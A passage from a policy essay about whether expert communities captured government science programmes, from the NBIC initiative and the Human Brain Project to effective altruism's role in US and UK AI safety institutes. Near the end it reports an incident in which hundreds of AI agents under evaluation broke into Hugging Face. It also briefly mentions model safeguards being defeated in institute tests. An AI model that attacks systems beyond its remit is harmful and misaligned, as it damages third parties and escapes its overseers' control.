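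Andler and colleagues also found that the United States had never adopted a national policy on convergence or human enhancement, although many Europeans assumed it had. The initiative's organisers seem to have wanted mainly to secure further funding after the nanotechnology programme, and the Americans the team interviewed did not take the grander visions at face value. Some researchers paid lip service to the visions to win grants, but a few cognitive scientists did consider enhancement worthwhile.

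Coenen, a leading critic of transhumanism, wrote this study with ten others, and it provides some of the best evidence against capture. His later essay is consistent with it. Transhumanists may have strongly influenced what people argued about but had very little influence on what laboratories did.

### The European alternative

The European Commission responded in December 2003 by appointing a group of 25 experts from the natural and social sciences, engineering, economics, history, philosophy and ethics. The group's report, *Converging Technologies*, written by Nordmann (2004), defines converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that enable one another in the pursuit of a common goal. Under this definition, somebody has to choose the goal. Roco and Bainbridge had chosen improving human performance, but a government could instead combine the same sciences to treat obesity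 or improve computers' handling of language.

The group proposed engineering "for" the mind and body, whereas some American enthusiasts wanted engineering "of" them. The European approach would include, for example, a device that helps people monitor their health, but not an implant to raise a healthy person's intelligence. The group's 16 recommendations included a permanent observatory to follow the research, social scientists working alongside engineers, and a strict separation from military aims.

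Europe's plan was not neutral either. The Commission had told the group to relate the technologies to European policy goals, and Nordmann's report linked them to the Lisbon strategy, the EU's plan for a competitive knowledge economy, as well as to social justice and the environment. The members discussed whether the risks outweighed the benefits and left the question open, but the report emphasised the opportunities. A speaker at the report's London launch wrote in *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA* that much of the debate was about Europe setting itself apart from the United States.

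Even so, within three years of the first definition of the problem, the European group gave governments a second, based on different values. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* says people came to see the group's definition as the official EU approach, although several Commission officials who shaped European policy had largely unconnected ideas. The vision that dominated one country's workshop therefore had a rival as soon as another government took an interest.

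### Keeping Drexler out

While the Foundation was publishing predictions about brain implants, the nanotechnology community was distancing itself from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the word "nanotechnology". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything from common materials. He also warned that self-replicating machines might run out of control and destroy everything. Coenen says these ideas considerably influenced policy discussions until the end of the 1990s. Then the computer scientist Bill Joy drew on Drexler's warnings in a widely read essay of 2000, which gave researchers who wanted public money a reason to keep away from Drexler. Coenen notes the paradox that leading figures in the NBIC initiative condemned Drexler's ideas while promoting other transhumanist ones.

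In 2003 Congress considered a bill to make the nanotechnology programme permanent. The House version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposed technology, including the main technical barriers and how long it might take. The final law, now in the U.S. Code, instead calls for a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them, could be used to make materials and devices. Chris Phoenix, a supporter of molecular manufacturing, complained that Congress had replaced it with a much more limited technology with a similar name (Rawstern, 2003). The science writer Philip Ball thought the wording seemed designed to avoid Drexler's model. He couldn't see the point of the new study, because chemists already knew that self-assembly worked (Nanotechnology Now, 2003).

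The change reportedly followed advice from the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Its spokesman, Mark Modzelewski, told a news magazine that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The remark appears in *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired.

There were also scientific reasons for doubt. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a molecular machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms in place. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins precisely. Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children. *Chemical & Engineering News* made their exchange its cover story on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed the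 law.

Evidence and concern for reputation probably both mattered, but they explain different decisions. In *Dear Mr. President*, Drexler asked for molecular machine systems to be a central priority of the national programme, and told policymakers they need not defer to "narrow technical experts". Many of those experts doubted that the machines could work, so the government had good reason to refuse. But their doubts were a poor reason to refuse a study that would have tested them. Fear of ridicule, and of public alarm about runaway machines, better explains that decision.

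The exclusion ended when the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, carried out the study and its committee chose to examine the broader question too. *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and favoured funding experiments that could test the theory. The Foresight Institute welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, but it fell far short of the central priority that Drexler had wanted. Most of the programme's scientists were sceptical of him because most qualified scientists were, so their numbers alone are not evidence of capture. Congress handled the objection badly, and an independent committee largely corrected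 that failure within three years.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project gave one scientist's vision far more money and more formal power. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer, down to the connections between its neurons. The project began in October 2013 as one of the EU's research flagships. By the summer of 2014 it had 113 partner organisations and an estimated €1.19 billion in promised funding over ten years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014).

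Many neuroscientists thought it was much too early to simulate the brain because they did not yet understand it. The dispute became public when the project's board planned to cut most of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core programme. The cut would have removed many of the people best able to judge whether a simulation behaved like a brain.

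On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* reported that they called the project "not on course" and asked for a careful review of its science and management before the Commission renewed its funding. They wanted independent reviewers and a transparent, accountable governing body. If the Commission could not provide these, they wanted it to spend the money on grants to individual researchers. They also threatened not to apply for the project's funding. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) counted over 500 signatures three days later, and the total eventually passed 750. The opposition therefore extended well beyond a few disappointed applicants, although we cannot tell from the signatures what share of European neuroscientists agreed,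 because people chose whether to sign.

In *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, a defender of the project said that it was a computing project and that its core money did not come from neuroscience. This affects whether the project counts as captured, because enthusiasm for simulation was less unusual among computer scientists than among neuroscientists, and whether it was over-represented depends on which group the project is compared with. Zachary Mainen, one of the letter's organisers, replied that the project's leaders had sold it to the public as neuroscience. He added that it counted on about €50 million a year from partner projects, as well as a similar sum from the Commission, and that most of the partners' money would come from national science budgets. If so, neuroscientists were right to expect a say in the project.

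The project's leaders said the letter saddened them but invited its signers to discuss their concerns (New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*). Grant's *Human Brain Project Addresses Detractors* reported that the leaders met some of the signers on 10 July. The Commission defended the project's right to set its own scope but agreed to examine how it was managed, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

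The project then brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with the critics on most points. It found that Markram chaired the project's decision-making bodies and also sat on the advisory boards to which he reported. The committee thought the project had raised unrealistic expectations, and recommended bringing cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the core. It also proposed new arrangements for running the project that would more clearly separate its leaders from those who oversaw them. Around the same time, the project's board voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that included Markram.

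Under its new leaders, the project concentrated on shared tools for brain research. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had cost about €600 million, roughly half the sum announced at the start. It had not simulated a whole human brain. It produced EBRAINS, an online platform for data and software, as well as a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas and computers modelled on networks of neurons. Its researchers had also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and were testing them in a clinical trial. These results are useful, but nobody knows what the same money would have produced if it had been spent on individual grants.

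Before 2015, this case came closest of the three to capture. One group controlled the agenda, had started to exclude a dissenting field and sat on the bodies meant to oversee it. The critics prevailed within nine months because they had some power of their own. Most did not depend on the project for money, the Commission had not yet approved the next phase, and a boycott would have embarrassed everyone involved.

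### The President's Council on Bioethics

President Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001, in the speech where he restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. He chose Leon Kass as its chairman. Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, was sceptical of many biomedical technologies and thought that people's instinctive repugnance could contain moral wisdom. In his executive order, Bush told the Council to set out competing moral positions fully, without making agreement its main concern. *What's the Use?* describes identifying points of disagreement as one of the functions of American bioethics commissions.

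The Council's first report, on human cloning, followed that instruction. In July 2002 all the members who took part wanted a ban on cloning to produce children. Ten of them favoured a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research, and seven would have allowed such cloning under regulation. Both groups explained their reasons in the report.

Elizabeth Blackburn, one of the dissenters, was a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco. She and another member, the geneticist Janet Rowley, had joined the Council knowing that they disagreed with Bush about embryo research. In *Reason as Our Guide*, Blackburn and Rowley (2004) complained that two later Council reports presented the science incompletely and perpetuated myths. One was on stem cells, and the other, *Beyond Therapy*, was on using biotechnology to enhance healthy people. The Council had also criticised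 the NBIC initiative's plans for enhancement, so some of the opposition to Roco and Bainbridge's visions came from a body that Blackburn thought too hostile to new technology.

The White House ended Blackburn's term on 27 February 2004, a week before the essay appeared. William May, an ethicist who had also disagreed with the administration, left too. Blackburn believed she lost her seat for opposing the restrictions on stem cell research. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics*, she also complained about how the Council had treated a dissent she submitted.

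Kass denied that Blackburn's opinions had anything to do with it. "This council is diverse by design," he told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*. He said the Council was turning from reproduction and genetics, which Blackburn knew well, to neuroscience. National Geographic's *Bioethics of–and in–the Brain* objected that none of the new members was a neuroscientist and that only one person on the Council did research in the field. One of the three newcomers, Benjamin Carson, was a brain surgeon, which partly fits Kass's explanation. The other two, Peter Lawler and Diana Schaub, were political scientists. Kass also said May had not wanted to continue, but May said leaving had not been his choice.

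These accounts don't establish why Blackburn lost her seat. Kass could have been sincere about neuroscience while the White House wanted fewer dissenters. But two critics left together, and Kass's stated reason explains the choice of only one of the three new members. BioWorld reported that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan sent Bush a protest letter signed by 180 bioethicists. Zon, Zoloth and Kadereit (2004), in *Taking the Stem Cell Debate to the Public*, accused the administration of "stacking the deck" with conservatives and said the Council had become irrelevant to scientists.

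Whether the membership was tilted depends on whether a bioethics council should reflect the views of biologists or of the public. Most biologists supported embryo research, but Cook (2004), in *Ethics as Our Guide*, pointed out that their support rested on a moral judgement that medical progress matters more than protecting embryos, on which biologists have no special authority. A spokeswoman for the Council said that at least six of the original 18 members had favoured stem cell research. That is at least a third, which would be low among biologists but is a substantial minority on a question that divided the public. McLaren (2004), in *Scientists and Bioethics Councils*, suggested a more modest standard, that a council of ten to twenty members needs at least two or three scientists who know the field and its recent findings. By that standard, losing Blackburn damaged the Council's grasp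 of the facts, regardless of how it affected the balance of moral opinion.

Some scientists also thought that Blackburn's side had avoided the moral question. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer regretted her dismissal, but in *Beyond Therapy …* (Sinsheimer, 2004) he rejected the argument that enhancement was no cause for worry because nobody could do it yet. He thought the Council was right to ask what would happen if the research succeeded.

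The Council had less effect on policy than the quarrel suggests. Bush had restricted stem cell funding before the Council existed, and Congress never passed the moratorium that the Council's majority recommended. President Obama dissolved the Council in 2009 and later appointed his own commission.

### Early signs and later corrections

In each case, the earliest warning came from how the programme worked, before anyone could judge its results. Roco and Bainbridge put their goal in the title of a report on technologies that could serve many other goals. Congress replaced a question about Drexler's machines with one that chemists could already answer. The rules of Markram's project gave him a position on the boards that were supposed to advise him, and the plan to cut cognitive neuroscience came within a year of the launch. When two dissenters left the Council together, the sign was weaker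 because presidents may choose their advisers, but it was still a good reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

People outside the dominant group made most of the corrections. How quickly they succeeded seems to have depended on whether the programme needed something from them. The Human Brain Project needed neuroscientists' cooperation and a new grant, and it changed within a year. The White House did not need bioethicists' approval, so Caplan's 180 signatures had no visible effect and the Council's critics had to wait for a new president. Drexler also had little to withhold, and his question got an official hearing only because a committee chose to interpret its instructions broadly.

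The NBIC initiative is the weakest example of capture, because its visions had little effect on research or national policy. The Council's early work does not show capture either, because the Council published the minority's case, but the removals of 2004 make its later claim to diversity harder to accept. The Human Brain Project came closest to meeting all four parts of the test, though its critics did change its leaders and aims. They had to do so from outside, after the project had committed to a simulation that it never produced.

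## Did one community gain too much influence over government AI safety work?

In 2023 the American and British governments began hiring people to study the dangers of advanced AI. Many of the candidates had ties to effective altruism (EA), and critics complained that one movement was gaining too much influence over public policy. The movement's defenders replied that governments were hiring the people who knew the subject. Both could be right, because EA donors had paid for much of the research that made those people experts.

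### Why effective altruists came early

Effective altruism (EA) began in Oxford among people who wanted to know which charities did the most good per pound donated. They looked for large, neglected problems that money or work could reduce. This led many to focus on malaria nets and deworming pills, and some on disasters that could end human history.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, makes such disasters seem far more important. If ten trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives in expectation, although the cut would almost certainly not change whether humanity survives. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate either number, and many people think it worse to let a living person die than to prevent a future person from existing.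 Someone who rejects longtermism but expects an AI catastrophe within thirty years can still want to prevent it for the sake of people already alive.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern research on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Nick Bostrom wrote a philosophy paper on the subject in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics kept away, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

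Federal agencies showed little interest in alignment, so the field relied on private donors. The best known is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that the foundation has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. EA dominates AI safety, partly because it entered the field first, but accounts for only a small part of the world's work on global health.

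As a result, a young researcher who wanted to work on catastrophic risks from AI often got training, a grant and colleagues through the movement without necessarily joining it. The phrase "ties to EA" therefore covers committed longtermists, people who once accepted a grant, and former colleagues of either group.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was indirectly paying for AI staff in Congress. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had effectively created a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. When the article appeared, more than a dozen fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader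 each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress might legislate on AI only once, in which case a law about distant dangers could leave present ones unaddressed.

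Other critics suspected a financial motive. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that licensing would protect such companies from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

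These facts weaken the claim that the network existed to enrich AI companies, but not Raji's complaint about attention, which would apply even if everyone involved were sincere.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organisation did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document partly contradicts him, because it said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a shared worldview. Politico established where the fellows worked but did not trace any bill's provisions to them, and several offices said senators or senior staff made the decisions.

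RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, a prominent figure in effective altruism, could decide how to spend it. That April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked because the plan was unfinished, and that its rules prevented donors from influencing its conclusions.

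In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. RAND's contribution reportedly included the requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models. If this is right, people close to EA helped to write the rules as well as to staff the offices that would apply them. But the order was much broader than RAND's reported contribution, also covering discrimination, privacy, competition and workers' rights.

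Matheny had worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show how he recruited Benjamin Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had been the center's founding director, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

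Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exporting advanced computer chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI companies were using such appointments to advance an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government. Buchanan says that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He adds that President Trump has hired AI experts under the same law. The documents show how Matheny hired him, but they don't show that a donor's wishes affected the chip policy. As the Examiner points out, donors often support people who already agree with them.

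### Advisers in Britain

Politico also claimed, based on reporting about appointments, partnerships and grants, that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. In March 2023 a government white paper described existential risks only as "high impact, low probability". Within six months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was mentioning such risks in speeches, planning an international summit on AI safety and funding a taskforce with £100 million. The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had warned in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI". Three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce announced in September had received money from donors linked to EA.

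A government spokesperson denied that EA had shaped the policy, and the timing allows another explanation. OpenAI's ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the following spring many well-known scientists and company heads signed public warnings about AI. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that think tanks like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he doubted they had become any better at it. He thought events had made ministers more willing to listen. Haas described much the same process, in which officials turn to an epistemic community after a shock. By this account, the community gained influence without needing a campaign because it had answers ready before the government asked for them.

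Some of the unease came from inside the field. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote "Democratising Risk", opposed sending staff from existential-risk organisations to work in government. He thought people with such close connections to AI companies could not expect the public to trust them as impartial regulators.

### The letter to NIST and Christiano's appointment

In mid-December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. According to VentureBeat, which relied on Politico's account of the letter, they criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for planned research grants. The concern centred on a possible grant to RAND.

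This complaint was easier to assess than an accusation of bias. NIST might still have chosen RAND in an open competition, but other institutions could have applied and NIST would have had to compare the applicants.

Three months later, VentureBeat reported that staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. The account of a "revolt" relied on at least two anonymous sources. VentureBeat did not say how many people had made the threat, and none of them spoke publicly. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through hiring without telling staff, and the order reportedly came from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

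The objection concerned Christiano's associations, and nobody in the article questioned his competence. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for work that the executive order required, such as testing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, were nervous about the institute's attempt to evaluate hypothetical risks without established methods. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists.

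She went ahead. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* is dated 16 April 2024 and names five people:

- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety;
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer;
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff;
- Rob Reich, senior adviser;
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's biographies, Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, where he pioneered a widely used method of training AI on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose project for testing advanced models became the independent non-profit METR. Russell was a social anthropologist who had run research programmes for the US military and intelligence agencies. Campbell had managed operations at an economic development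 agency. Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to make sure the institute heard from civil society. Latonero had worked on NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks.

Only Christiano's biography mentions alignment research, so a simple count of the leadership does not suggest a takeover. But a count weights every post equally. Christiano was to design and run the tests of advanced models, the institute's main technical work, while Reich's title was adviser.

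Axios quoted praise for Christiano from the former national security adviser Susan Rice and from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar took the appointment as evidence of a "neutral, and balanced" approach. Their support indicates that respected foreign policy figures trusted him, but it does not help settle whether the institute also needed someone with different assumptions.

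### How closed is the community?

Academic critics focused more on how the community forms its beliefs than on individual appointments. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that recruitment and research reinforced each other, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into a single epistemic community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

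They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums about doing the most good and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that members of the same community post on those forums. The people who persuaded her that the problem matters also supply most of the research she uses to judge it, though nobody deceives or pressures her.

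This is a plausible account of how correlated error could arise, but not a measurement of it. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied one community in depth and did not compare it with others, so we cannot tell from their work whether a student of climate science or economics has a more varied education. A field's conclusions can also be correct even if its members entered it by the same route.

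In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected to the content of the research. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. They thought the dominant technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and wanted governments to take a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying AI within the wider social systems it belongs to. For example, a technical test might show whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A sociotechnical study would also examine who could get the materials, whether suppliers check their customers and what pressures led the company to release the model.

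Lazar and Nelson wanted governments to deal with potential dangers as well as current ones, so their proposal would have widened the agenda while keeping catastrophe on it. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. The US AI Safety Institute also recruited from this side of the argument when it recruited Reich, who held senior positions at Stanford, including at the institute that co-hosted the meeting.

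Transformer reports that many of the community's members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Members often publish on the community's own forums instead of in journals. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why, one reason he heard was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

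There are practical reasons for this. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time in AI, and overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to do the job. Members of the community also disagree with each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for research into the internal mechanisms of AI models "misguided", and attributed that enthusiasm partly to grantmakers and the leaders of Anthropic. His criticism also suggests that a few people can influence what everyone else studies.

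In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers for five good practices. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Four reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack, and nine discussed their limitations seriously.

The sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie did all the coding himself. A study of at least thirty papers with a second coder is under way. The pilot also had no comparison group, and Navaie says independent verification is limited in mainstream AI research too. His results support calling for outside checks on alignment research, especially when a government relies on it, but they cannot show that EA made the field worse than neighbouring fields.

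### Who else knew the subject, and who else was worried?

Supporters and critics of the network agreed that Washington had too few staff who understood technology, according to Politico. Zwetsloot said that offices should ideally employ their own experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. Civil rights and consumer groups had begun to organise their own briefings, but Raji thought they had much less money and coordination than the network.

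Alarm about AI also extended beyond EA. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll, 70 per cent of Americans agreed with it. At the British summit in November 2023, governments including those of China and the United States declared that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

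Some of this evidence is not independent of the movement. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Nobody paid the scientists to sign, but a community with money can choose which question to put to them. Someone can also agree that a danger should be a priority without ranking it above bias or fraud.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of surveyed machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for AI safety, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. This result needs careful interpretation, because the researchers were asked about making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions, and someone who had never heard of longtermism could want all three.

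In January 2024, people outside the effective altruism movement gave VentureBeat a variety of opinions. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not think language models threatened human existence. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, called the philosophical dispute unhelpful but said RAND promoted diversity of thought. Mark Beall, formerly head of AI policy at the Pentagon, said officials there had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived, and that it was wrong to think someone had duped them.

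By 2026, people could point to actual incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR grew out of Christiano's organisation, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first. In September Senator Josh Hawley, who had worked with Blumenthal on the licensing plan in 2023, opened an inquiry. People can worry about a break-in that has already happened without holding a theory about the far future. The attack makes it harder to dismiss concern about uncontrolled agents as science fiction, though it provides little evidence about the probability of extinction.

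In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examine what AI safety researchers study. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to 1 November 2023, added papers that followed from eleven influential ones, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour, contained the papers on superintelligent AI and existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of engineering safety in aviation and medicine, but they still support research on existential risk.

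Their method partly determined this result. They searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the sample includes a lot of ordinary engineering. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where the EA-linked community publishes much of its work, and included only the more influential preprints. They acknowledge these limits. The review is good evidence that many people outside EA work on making AI safe, but it cannot measure EA's share of the research on catastrophe.

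Whether EA was over-represented in government depends partly on the comparison group. It probably was relative to everyone who works on reliable AI, but it may not have been relative to the few people who in 2023 knew how to test a large language model for dangerous abilities. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the wider definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. A government that accepted this definition would recruit from the larger group, so its choice of definition would affect who counted as qualified as much as any decision about an individual.

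### What the institutes studied

If one worldview had captured the institutes, the effects should be visible in their work. Raji and Venkatasubramanian predicted that a focus on catastrophe would crowd out attention to present harms, and Raji expected it to lead to rules that favoured leading companies. The staff in VentureBeat's report feared for NIST's objectivity.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, promised to test AI systems for abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, security and loss of human control. The institute's evaluation results of May 2024 covered less. It had tested five language models on chemistry and biology, hacking, carrying out tasks as agents, and resisting users who tried to get round their safeguards. Several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but the agents failed at longer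 tasks, and simple tricks defeated the safeguards of all five models.

The American institute did similar work. In July 2024 it published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In November it and the British institute jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude, assessing its skills in biology, hacking and writing software, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST also published a report that month on identifying AI-generated content and preventing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented to them.

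The critics were therefore largely right about subject matter, since both institutes gave far less attention to bias and discrimination than to weapons and hacking. They were less accurate about the rest. Congress did not pass a licensing law. The institutes' published tests measured what existing models could do and reported the models' failures as well as their alarming successes, so readers did not have to accept a forecast about superintelligence. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which covers bias, also remained in use.

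EA's role in causing the emphasis is harder to establish. Defence and intelligence agencies have long dealt with weapons and hacking, and had their own reasons to want such tests. The executive order had directed NIST to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks several months before Christiano arrived, and a head of AI safety with no connection to EA would have faced the same instruction. If RAND influenced the order, as Politico reported, the community affected the agenda earlier, when officials were defining the task, and replacing Christiano would not have undone that influence.

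Critics got some response. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, replied that even this speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for which the British institute provided much of the secretariat, covered bias, privacy, jobs and copyright as well as loss of control. Its reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which focus on AI's current effects on society, along with RAND and the EA-linked Centre for the Governance of AI.

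Harris's speech and the report broadened what governments said about AI more than what the institutes tested. That is evidence of disproportionate influence over the agenda. It falls short of capture because elected governments could still change the institutes' leaders and instructions, as the Trump administration did in 2025. No one knows whether a differently staffed institute would have tested for different dangers. Comparing the American and British institutes doesn't help, because they recruited from the same small community, worked for governments with similar security concerns and ran some tests together.

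## Does removing a distrusted community restore balance?

In early March 2025, under the new Trump administration, NIST sent new terms to the outside organisations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The administration later renamed the institute twice, and two directors left within four months. Critics had blamed the institute's priorities partly on the community that supplied its experts, so these changes offer some evidence on whether a government can balance a programme by removing people and ideas it distrusts. The evidence is hard to interpret because the administration also wanted faster AI development and was in a dispute with one of the companies whose models the institute tested.

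### New terms and new names

NIST used to list "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of its partners. According to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, its new agreement with them dropped all three terms and prioritised "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The agreement no longer encouraged partners to fix models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth, or to develop tools for labelling synthetic content. NIST also asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

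Two researchers who had worked with the institute criticised the changes anonymously. One predicted that AI would become unfair and unsafe, though the wording of an agreement isn't enough to support that prediction. The other asked what it meant for humans to flourish. Partners would also need to know what counted as ideological bias. One test is to give a model two requests that differ only in the political party they mention and compare the answers. The same method can reveal discrimination by sex or race, so NIST did not have to stop studying one kind of bias to study the other.

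NIST dropped the language about both safety and fairness, so the agreement did not give present harms the attention that Deborah Raji and other critics had wanted in 2023.

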